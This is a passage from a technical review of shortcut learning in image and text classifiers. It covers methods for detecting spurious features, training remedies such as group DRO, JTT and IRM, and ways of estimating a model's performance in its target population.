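The acne network was much less sensitive for older patients, and its features contained a lot of information about age. Because its fairness did not vary significantly with that information, Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the lower sensitivity. Acne may look different in older patients, or their labels may be less reliable. But the acne correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data. The p-value also depends on the number of networks trained, and with 125 networks the same correlation would have given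 a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The acne result is better read as uncertain than as evidence against a shortcut.

### Locating a known attribute in the image

An investigator may suspect that a network uses an attribute such as sex as a shortcut without knowing where in the image the network detects it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for these locations with attribution maps, which score each part of an image by how much it contributed to a prediction. They compare maps from three networks: the one under investigation, one trained to predict the attribute, and a reference network trained for the original task on data in which the attribute and the label are almost unrelated. They mark a possible shortcut where the investigated network's map resembles the attribute network's map more than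 the reference network can explain. They then group images with similar patterns, because a network may use the background in some photographs and clothing in others.

Tests of the method used five datasets with deliberately introduced strong correlations. In the chest X-rays, the maps highlighted the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs as possible shortcuts for sex. The groups also helped find errors. The 20% of images that the method rated riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors.

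Covering the marked regions reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by up to 11.8 percentage points in one chest X-ray network, but widened it by up to 7.4 points in a Waterbirds network. Scaling down the shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the task regions worked more consistently. Because this changes two things at once, it is weaker evidence that the marked shortcut regions caused the gap. In tissue slides, where the staining of the whole image reveals the hospital, scaling down the shortcut regions alone did not reliably help. Achara and colleagues warn against treating their maps as ground truth about what causes a prediction.

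### Removing what the model is supposed to see

Investigators who don't suspect a particular feature can still test for a shortcut if they know where the evidence should be. A network meant to find cancer in the pancreas, for example, should fail when the pancreas is removed from the scans. Mahmood and colleagues based a set of sanity tests for radiology on this idea and tried them on 164 CT scans, half showing a normal pancreas and half one with a tumour. They trained separate networks on four versions of the scans and tested each network on withheld scans of the same version.

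| What the scans showed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Scan with the pancreas erased | 0.97 |
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Image noise only | 0.98 |

The noise images came from subtracting neighbouring slices of each scan, which cancels most of the anatomy, and averaging small uniform patches of what remained. A network trained on these images still distinguished normal scans from cancer scans almost perfectly. The normal scans came from one archive and were made on Philips and Siemens scanners, while the cancer scans came from another and were made on General Electric scanners, so the noise could have revealed the manufacturer.

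The noise result proves that the collection contains a shortcut, but not that a network trained on whole scans uses the noise. That network did significantly worse on noise images, which were unlike anything in its training. It did about as well on scans with the pancreas erased as on complete ones, which is stronger evidence that it uses a shortcut. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the network could still get some legitimate information from the shape of the erased area or from surrounding tissue distorted by a tumour.

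Mahmood and colleagues did not plant any shortcuts or run the tests on a collection without shortcuts, so their study does not measure how often the tests miss a shortcut or raise a false alarm. Each withheld set had only 17 scans, although they repeated the procedure in five-fold cross-validation. The erasure test would also miss a shortcut inside the pancreas, such as a difference in how far the injected contrast agent had spread when the scan began.

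### Clustering explanation maps

Attribution maps can also help find shortcuts that nobody suspected. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) proposed one method for this, Spectral Relevance Analysis. The investigator computes a map for every image, shrinks the maps to a low resolution and groups similar ones together. A person then inspects the groups. If most maps for pneumonia highlight the lungs but one group highlights a corner of the X-ray, the person looks at those corners and may find a hospital's metal token. The method reduces thousands of maps to a few patterns, but a person still has to work out what a pattern means.

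The main objection comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artifacts in image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on those artifacts, and tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, methods that measure how strongly a concept influences a prediction, and methods that list the training cases most relevant to a prediction. None worked well when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the artifact was not a visible object. For example, an attribution map can highlight a blurred background without showing the user that the blur is the reason for the prediction.

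Adebayo and colleagues also found that attribution maps sometimes wrongly indicated that a model relied on a spurious feature. An investigator could therefore waste effort on a harmless feature while missing a real shortcut.

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses, and that some explanations may be effective after all. Their argument is about how much information an explanation contains about a shortcut, and a person who sees only the explanation may still fail to extract that information.

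### Confirming suspicions by editing text

Another response to the unreliability of explanations is to use them only to suggest possible shortcuts, which the investigator then tests by intervening. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this approach for text classifiers, using a language model instead of attribution maps to suggest the shortcuts. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One program checks whether a sentence contains "not", "never" or a similar word. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

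The next stage tests whether a trained classifier relies on each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label is still correct. UNMASK confirms a pattern if rewriting lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

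Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to BERT and RoBERTa, two small pretrained language models, after training them on a large collection of premises and hypotheses. The filters selected ten patterns from 625 proposals, including word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had found by hand. The edits confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected only BERT, a difference that correlations in the data could not have revealed because both models had trained on the same data.

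The UNMASK experiments did not plant shortcuts, so their miss rate can only be judged from indirect evidence. In the CivilComments collection of online comments, annotators had recorded eight demographic identities. UNMASK's patterns covered six of them but missed "male" and "female". The one pattern that failed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa may also be a real shortcut that the test missed. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the confirmed patterns, but the test had only 27 pairs of texts and therefore little statistical power.

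A check for false alarms used film reviews. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" were strongly correlated with the label, but rewriting the reviews without them barely changed BERT's predictions. UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the words express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to recognise.

The results on toxic comments are harder to interpret. UNMASK confirmed all ten of its patterns there, and the one with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so it is doubtful that they are spurious, even if the classifier depends on them.

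The edits are also imperfect. A human reviewer judged that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept their correct label. Rewriting a sentence can change its length or style as well as the targeted pattern. UNMASK also often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change can exceed the effect of any single pattern.

Interventions therefore answer only half of the objection by Adebayo and colleagues. They can expose a false alarm, because editing a feature that the model ignores should leave its predictions unchanged, but they can't find a shortcut that nobody proposed. UNMASK can propose only patterns that a short program can check, which excludes differences in topic or style. Blurred backgrounds pose the same problem in images. A network trained to detect differences in sharpness might find the blur easily, but an investigator would have to suspect blur before building such a network.

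## Can training stop a model from relying on shortcuts?

Once a developer has identified a shortcut, several training methods can greatly reduce a model's reliance on it. Most need labels for the spurious feature, either for every training case or for a smaller set used in tuning. Most also lower average accuracy on data with the original correlation.

### Waterbirds and CelebA as test cases

Researchers usually compare these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its training set has 4,795 images: about 3,500 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs, and its smallest group, blond men, has 1,387.

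The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, in the usual way. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

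### Giving rare groups more weight

The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. A developer can collect more conflicting cases, discard aligned ones or show the network the rare cases more often. Discarding images until the four Waterbirds groups were the same size would leave 224 images, 56 per group, which is less than 5% of the training set. Sampling each group equally often keeps every image, but it shows the network each image of a waterbird on land about 60 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

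Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum covers the n_g training cases in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it takes a case from one group and raises that group's weight, with a larger increase when the loss on the case is larger. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the network by a step proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore have more influence on later updates.

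Sagawa and colleagues compared both methods with standard training. They also used MultiNLI, a collection of premises and hypotheses in which negation words correlate with contradiction. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Standard training | Groups sampled equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
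| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than standard training, apparently because the network fitted the rarest group better but the other groups worse.

Group DRO can fail in a large network that fits every training case, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is almost nothing left to minimise. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it unchanged at 41.1% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a much stronger penalty on large weights, so that the network could no longer fit everything. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. With the same penalty, worst-group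 accuracy under standard training fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because the network fitted the common groups better by fitting the rare ones worse.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land, so training focuses more on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

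Both methods require a label for the spurious feature in every training case, but the labels can be imperfect. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups. Both methods also need some conflicting cases. The COVID-19 datasets that took positives and negatives from separate sources had none, so no weighting could help and a developer would have to collect new data.

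Balancing the classes can also help, and it doesn't require knowing the spurious feature, as *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) notes. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that class balancing brings worst-group accuracy close to that of group DRO on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

### Learning from a first model's errors

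Labelling the spurious feature can be expensive. For CivilComments, someone has to record every demographic identity mentioned in each comment. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice (JTT), avoids this for the training set:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early so that it does not memorise the training set.
2. List the training cases that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on data in which each listed case appears λ times and every other case once.

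The method depends on the first network relying on the shortcut, so that its errors include many cases where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the list of errors contained 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Across four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO.

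Part of the gain on Waterbirds comes from balancing the classes. About half of the listed images showed waterbirds on water, an aligned group, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed those images from the list, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.

### Why the validation data matter

JTT needs labels for the spurious feature only in the validation set, where Liu and colleagues used them to choose λ, the stopping time and other settings by worst-group accuracy. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are below those for standard training, whose settings they had also chosen by worst-group accuracy.

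If the validation set shares the correlation, average accuracy can be higher for a model that relies on the shortcut, as with the two cow classifiers. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training had an average accuracy 3.5 points higher than group DRO, but a worst-group accuracy 27.7 points lower.

Tuning is easier on Waterbirds than usual because Sagawa and colleagues put equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water in its validation set. They warn that tuning on a skewed set could be much noisier. A random split of the same size, about 1,200 images, would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, roughly a tenth as many as the balanced set, so one more error would change that group's accuracy by 7 percentage points.

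Liu and colleagues found that JTT could work with few labelled validation examples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% when they tuned on 119 images, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, it was 82.2% when they tuned on 993 photographs. Only about eight of those would show blond men if the proportions matched the training set, so chance may have affected the result.

Tuning without such labels is harder. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, selected settings by accuracy on the class with the lowest accuracy (for example, blond or not blond), which requires only the ordinary labels. With those settings, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.2% on Waterbirds, little better than the 69.1% for standard training. On CelebA it reached 48.3%, below the 57.6% for standard training.

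### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed an approach that requires less computation. The developer trains a network in the usual way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on data in which the groups are balanced. Only the retraining data, which can be a small set, needs labels for the spurious feature.

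Training only the last layer on clean images can reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts if the frozen layers have already encoded the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments suggest that they often have, since this method removed most of the extra error caused by skewed data.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested last-layer retraining without labels for the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 73.7% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose from 84.1% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and fell from 95.0% to 93.6% on CelebA. The Waterbirds averages are probably not comparable with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because averaging over the balanced test set gives the rare groups more weight.

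The choice of data for the last layer also matters. A network that has memorised its training images makes almost no errors on them, so retraining the last layer on the same images corrects little. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the feature layers on one part of the data and the last layer on another. The method adds one setting, the share of data that goes to each part, and it generally compared well with group DRO and JTT.

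Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, changes a network's last layer in only a few directions. They train the network on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to correct it. MARLA gives each case in that 20% more weight the lower the network's probability for the correct label. It then finds the directions in which the features of the heavily weighted cases vary most, and learns a correction to the network's outputs along only those directions.

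Without group labels, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. A version that could change the whole last layer reached 82.0% on Waterbirds, so limiting changes to part of that layer helped. A low probability for the assigned label can also mean that the label is wrong. No method that changes only the last layer can recover a core feature that the earlier layers failed to encode.

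### Comparing several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals. A spurious feature may predict the label more reliably in some environments than in others, while a core feature should predict it equally well in all of them. IRM therefore looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every environment, as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) explains.

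That condition is hard to enforce directly. In practice, researchers minimise a loss with a penalty, which *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives as

Σ [R_e(f) + α (dR_e(t·f)/dt)²], with the derivative taken at t = 1

The sum runs over the environments. R_e is the average loss in environment e, t rescales the model's output, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in environment e.

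Suppose the background indicates the correct animal in 95% of photographs from one region and 80% from another, while a blurred outline does so in 85% of photographs from both. With equal numbers of photographs from each region, the background is right 87.5% of the time. A rule that follows the background with 87.5% confidence is underconfident in the first region and overconfident in the second. The derivatives are −0.146 and +0.146, and their squares sum to 0.043, so the penalty is 0.043α. A rule that follows the outline with 85% confidence has no penalty, because that confidence is correct in both regions. Summed over the two regions, the cross-entropy loss is 0.845 for the outline rule and 0.754 for the background rule, so standard training selects the background rule. IRM selects the outline rule once α exceeds about 2.2.

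The developer doesn't have to name the spurious feature, but has to supply environments in which its correlation with the label differs. If the background predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in both regions, a rule based on it would have no penalty either. Some later methods use auxiliary information to learn how to divide the data into environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one of them, called ZIN.

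A small IRM penalty doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped using the spurious feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can have a near-zero penalty and match the intended model on almost all the training data, yet behave like a model trained the standard way in an environment far from the training ones. A developer would most want IRM to help in such environments.

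IRM has had mixed results. Gourabathina and colleagues gave it labels for one patient attribute in the CheXpert X-rays and measured accuracy on groups defined by both race and gender. With race labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 71.4%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 81.0%. Without any group labels, IRM had lower worst-group accuracy than standard training on two sets of medical records. It fell from 93.3% to 89.9% on GRACE, a registry of heart patients, and from 72.1% to 64.7% on MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive-care records.

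### Separating features inside the network

Other methods are designed to keep the spurious feature out of the part of the network that makes the prediction. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares several of them. In one, adversarial training, two classifiers read the same features, one to predict the disease and the other to predict the spurious feature. Training adjusts the shared layers to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate.

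The other methods divide the network's features into two parts, one to predict the disease and one to predict the spurious feature. The training loss is the classification loss plus λ times a measure of how strongly the two parts depend on each other. Müller and Berens tried three such measures, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information, both of which are zero only when the two parts are independent.

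They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. They trained others to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the spurious feature. In both training sets, 95% of cases were aligned. The table gives AUROC on test sets where the correlation was absent and on test sets where it was reversed (95% of cases conflicting).

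| Method | X-rays, no correlation | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, no correlation | Eye scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

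Rebalancing, or sampling the rare combinations more often, achieved nearly all of the improvement on the X-rays. Distance correlation barely helped there on its own, perhaps because disease and sex were strongly associated in the training data. A network can't predict both accurately from independent sets of features when they are associated, and rebalancing removes that conflict. The mutual information method worked without rebalancing, but it took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

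Removing more information about the spurious feature did not always improve the diagnosis. After rebalancing, a separate classifier could still identify the patient's sex from the diagnostic features with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation cut this to 54%, close to chance, but raised the AUROC on the reversed set only from 0.84 to 0.85. On the eye scans, the same addition cut the accuracy of detecting the filter from 80% to 55% and raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98.

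All the methods in this comparison require a label for the spurious feature in every training image. They also helped little when the correlation was weaker. In a third dataset, of handwritten digits, they did not help substantially until the spurious feature matched the label in more than 85% of training cases. Corrections for patient attributes that work at one hospital can also fail at another.

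### Comparisons with careful standard training

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for generalising to new environments and found that carefully tuned standard training performed as well as the specialised methods. Specialised methods have produced large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, but under different test conditions. On Waterbirds, the groups in the test set also occur in training, and researchers usually tune on validation data labelled by group, advantages that a developer preparing a model for an unfamiliar environment doesn't have.

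A reported gain also depends on how well the researchers tuned standard training. On Waterbirds, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, 60.0% when they trained to convergence, and 72.6% when Liu and colleagues tuned it. A method that reaches 80% could therefore appear to add from about 7 to 73 percentage points.

Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) compared 24 existing methods, though they did not test every method on every dataset. On GRACE, where most methods had no group labels, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%, higher than 13 of the 15 alternatives. MARLA reached 94.2%, but the difference was within the variation between runs, and the other method that scored higher used group labels in validation. GRACE differs from Waterbirds as a test, however, because its weak groups are those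 with few patients, and standard training was already accurate on them.

Specialised methods helped much more where standard training failed. On the CheXpert X-rays, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%, compared with 75.8% for last-layer retraining and 75.3% for MARLA. Retraining the classifier with balanced classes, a much simpler method, reached 74.6%. But all three methods lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to about 79%, so a developer would need to know how common each group is in the target population to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

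### Several shortcuts at once

Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another, as Li et al. found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Suppose both the background and a nearby object usually match the label. If a developer balances only the background, the object still predicts the label, and the network may rely on it more because the background no longer helps. Müller and Berens raise the same concern about COVID-19 X-rays, where a network that stops using the lettering might use some other difference between the sources instead.

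As the number of known features grows, there is soon too little data to balance them all. With two classes and five yes/no features, there are 2⁶ = 64 groups. Even with only two spurious features, if each matches the label in 95% of cases and they vary independently within each class, both conflict with the label in 0.25% of cases, or about 12 images in a training set the size of Waterbirds.

Leaving a group out of group DRO can increase the error rate on that group. Suppose standard training produces a network with error rates of 5%, 20% and 10% on groups A, B and C, while another network has error rates of 15%, 15% and 40%. Group DRO, given only A and B, selects the second network because its highest error rate on those two groups is 15% instead of 20%. But its error rate on C is 40% instead of 10%. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that for at least one group, though not necessarily every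 group, leaving it out either makes standard training an equally good solution to the group DRO problem or allows a solution that is worse for that group than standard training.

In practice, incomplete knowledge of the groups was often better than none. On CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues labelled one identity at a time and measured accuracy over all the identity groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was between 62.9% and 66.7%, depending on the known identity, compared with 48.0% for standard training. MARLA, which used the known identity only for tuning, reached 65.2% to 66.8%.

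### Larger models and broader pretraining

Pretraining could reduce reliance on shortcuts in two ways. A network that has already learned to recognise birds needs fewer conflicting cases to learn the right rule. A broad pretraining dataset may also contain many combinations that are rare in the developer's own data, such as waterbirds on land.

Some results for recent multimodal models are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of size or pretraining on shortcuts. On MicroVQA, images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score about twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the two models differ in many ways. Larger versions of LLaVA-OneVision were no better than smaller ones at answering VSI-Bench questions without visual input. That score doesn't measure what a model relies on when it has the visual input.

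There is stronger evidence that ordinary pretraining is not enough. All the image networks that Sagawa and Gourabathina and their colleagues tested were pretrained, but standard training on skewed data still left large gaps between groups. In Verma's study of fake news, the pretrained DistilBERT did worse on new subjects than a simple linear classifier. Neither result shows how much worse the same networks would have done without pretraining.

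Further training can also improve CLIP, a model with broader pretraining on images and their captions. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) hid the image regions that a network depended on most and trained it to recognise the object from the rest of the image. This improved CLIP's accuracy by 5.70% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions such as drawings. CLIP had evidently been relying on fewer cues than it could use, but those cues were not necessarily spurious, because the hidden regions often contained part of the object.

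Making a model larger can increase its reliance on shortcuts. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased towards easily available features, and a larger network can more easily memorise the training examples that conflict with a shortcut. More data do not necessarily help. Müller and Berens point out that pooling data from different hospitals can create spurious correlations even at large scale, and that a smaller dataset, carefully assembled to avoid them, can produce a model that performs better elsewhere.

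## How can performance in the target population be estimated?

To estimate how well a model will perform in use, a developer has to specify the target population before choosing the test set. A description such as "adults who have a chest X-ray in this hospital's emergency department next year, before treatment" is specific enough to show which machines will take the images, roughly how common pneumonia will be and whether patients will already have chest tubes, while "detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays" is too vague.

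### Sampling the target population

Testing on a random sample of target cases requires the fewest assumptions. Spurious features have about the same correlation with the label in the sample as in the target, so the developer doesn't need to know what they are. The sample can also be fairly small. For the cow classifier that relied on the background, a random sample of 400 photographs from the population where half the cases are aligned would estimate its accuracy (69.0%) to within about 4.5 points. That is precise enough to show that its original score of 95.1% is far too high for this population.

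If only 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 400 will include about four who have it, too few to estimate how many ill patients the model misses. For rare conditions like this, the developer can sample likely positives more often, such as patients whose records mention the disease, and then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A patient who had a 1 in 10 chance of selection then counts ten times as much as one who was certain to be selected. This weighting restores the target population's proportions as long as every case in that population had some chance of selection.

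Old records represent the past, so a prospective test uses new cases as they arrive. In a silent test, doctors don't see the model's predictions for current patients, so the predictions cannot influence care. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the intended use. If one hospital will use the model, testing it on later patients from that hospital and then running a silent test may be enough to check its predictions. Tests at other institutions become important if the model will be used more widely.

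Prospective testing still assumes that later patients will resemble those in the test. *From bedside to bench* argues that no tool is ever "fully validated", because populations and care keep changing. Repeating the test after deployment is harder, since doctors who act on a prediction can change the outcome that the test records.

Developers who cannot yet collect cases from the target population often test on external data instead. The resulting score measures performance at the hospital that supplied the data, and applying it to the target population assumes that the relevant correlations are the same in both. Some shortcuts also work on external data, as they did in the external COVID-19 data, so this kind of test can miss them.

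### Keeping each source on one side of the split

A developer with data from several hospitals can imitate an external test by holding out whole hospitals. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this changes the results. The study used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 tissue slides from many hospitals, which prepare, stain and scan tissue differently.

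Networks identified the hospital from a slide with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer type. Standardising the colours lowered the averages, but they stayed above 0.850. A network that received only patients' clinical information averaged 0.623, which suggests that most of the clues came from the slides' preparation rather than from differences between patients.

Training a network to classify cancers may even make the hospital easier to identify from the network's features. *Biased data, biased AI* identified the hospital with more than 86% accuracy using features from a network trained to classify cancers in the same collection, compared with 70% using features from a network with the same structure trained on non-medical objects.

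Howard and colleagues then trained networks to predict 58 characteristics, including mutations, tumour stage, ancestry and survival, and compared two kinds of three-fold cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation could spread a hospital's slides across all three parts, while preserved-site cross-validation kept them in one. Assigning whole hospitals at random could put most patients with a mutation in one part, so the researchers used an optimisation method to make the proportion of patients with each characteristic as equal as possible across the parts. This method matched the balance of ordinary cross-validation for 32 of the 58 characteristics.

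Keeping each hospital's data in a single fold lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they had been able to predict under ordinary cross-validation. The AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507 for ancestry in breast cancer patients, and from 0.733 to 0.470 for mutations of the gene *RHOA* in head and neck cancer.

Part of such a drop could occur without a shortcut, because unfamiliar staining might make any slide harder to read. But scores for several features that pathologists recognise under the microscope, such as tumour grade, hardly changed. General difficulty with new slides would have lowered those scores too, so reliance on the hospital better explains most of the large drops.

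Preserved-site cross-validation estimates performance at a new hospital that resembles those in the collection. If the model will be used only at the original hospitals, and their patients and procedures stay the same, this estimate may be too low and a random split may be more appropriate. Holding out hospitals also doesn't remove a correlation they all share, such as the one between chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend external validation as well, followed by prospective tests at individual hospitals if the outcome varies greatly between them.

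### Reporting and reweighting groups

When the developer knows the spurious feature, the existing test set may be enough. Suppose the test cases fall into groups defined by the label and the feature together, and let a_g be the model's accuracy on group g and q_g that group's share of the target population. The estimated target accuracy is

Σ q_g a_g

This extends the earlier formula for aligned and conflicting cases to any number of groups. Developers can get the same result by weighting each test case in group g by q_g/p_g, where q_g is the group's share of the target population and p_g is its share of the test set.

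For the cow classifier, conflicting cases make up 5% of the test set and 50% of the target population, so each gets a weight of 10. Each aligned case gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The weighted accuracy is 69.0%, as calculated earlier. This estimate is correct if accuracy within each group is the same in the target population as in the test set.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on a few cases. If n_g is the number of test cases in group g, the standard error is

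√(Σ q_g² a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g)

For the cow classifier, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±2.2 points, compared with ±0.4 for the original score. For a group with only 14 test cases, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 13 points.

The method fails when the test set lacks a group, because weighting the other groups can't show how accurate the model is on the missing one. Suppose the missing group makes up 10% of the target population and the model is 90% accurate on the rest. The known groups contribute 81 percentage points, so the target accuracy could be anywhere from 81% to 91%. In the COVID-19 collections with separate sources for positives and negatives, both conflicting groups are missing, and the range may be too wide to be useful.

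Reweighting also fails when nobody has identified the spurious feature. A developer might reweight the test set to match the target population's mix of ages and scanners while the model relies on the lettering in the corner of the X-ray. If the lettering still matches the diagnosis more often in the reweighted test set than in the target population, the performance estimate remains too high.

If the target frequencies are unknown, the developer can report accuracy for each group and let each hospital apply its own frequencies. Accuracy on any mixture of the tested groups will be at least the worst-group accuracy, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. For the cow classifier, that minimum is 40%. AUROC isn't a weighted average of the group AUROCs, because some of the patient pairs it compares span two groups. To estimate it for the target population, a developer can weight each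 pair by the product of the two patients' weights.

### An estimate from shuffled data

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate external performance without external data or a suspected shortcut feature. The study used 13 medical datasets, covering X-rays, CT scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), lung sounds and written hospital records. The models' AUROC averaged 0.87 in internal tests and 0.68 in external ones.

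Their method assumes that evidence that remains predictive in other populations lies in the structure of the data, such as the outline of a heart or the order of words. They train a second model on data shuffled to remove this structure. For an X-ray, they shuffle all the pixels, which leaves the number of pixels at each brightness unchanged. For an ECG, they shuffle the time points within each lead, and for text, they shuffle the words and the letters within words. They reshuffle the data on every pass and also test the second model on shuffled cases.

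If the shuffled data contained nothing useful, the second model's AUROC would be 0.5. Ong Ly and colleagues treat anything above that as the contribution of shortcuts and subtract it from the ordinary score:

estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

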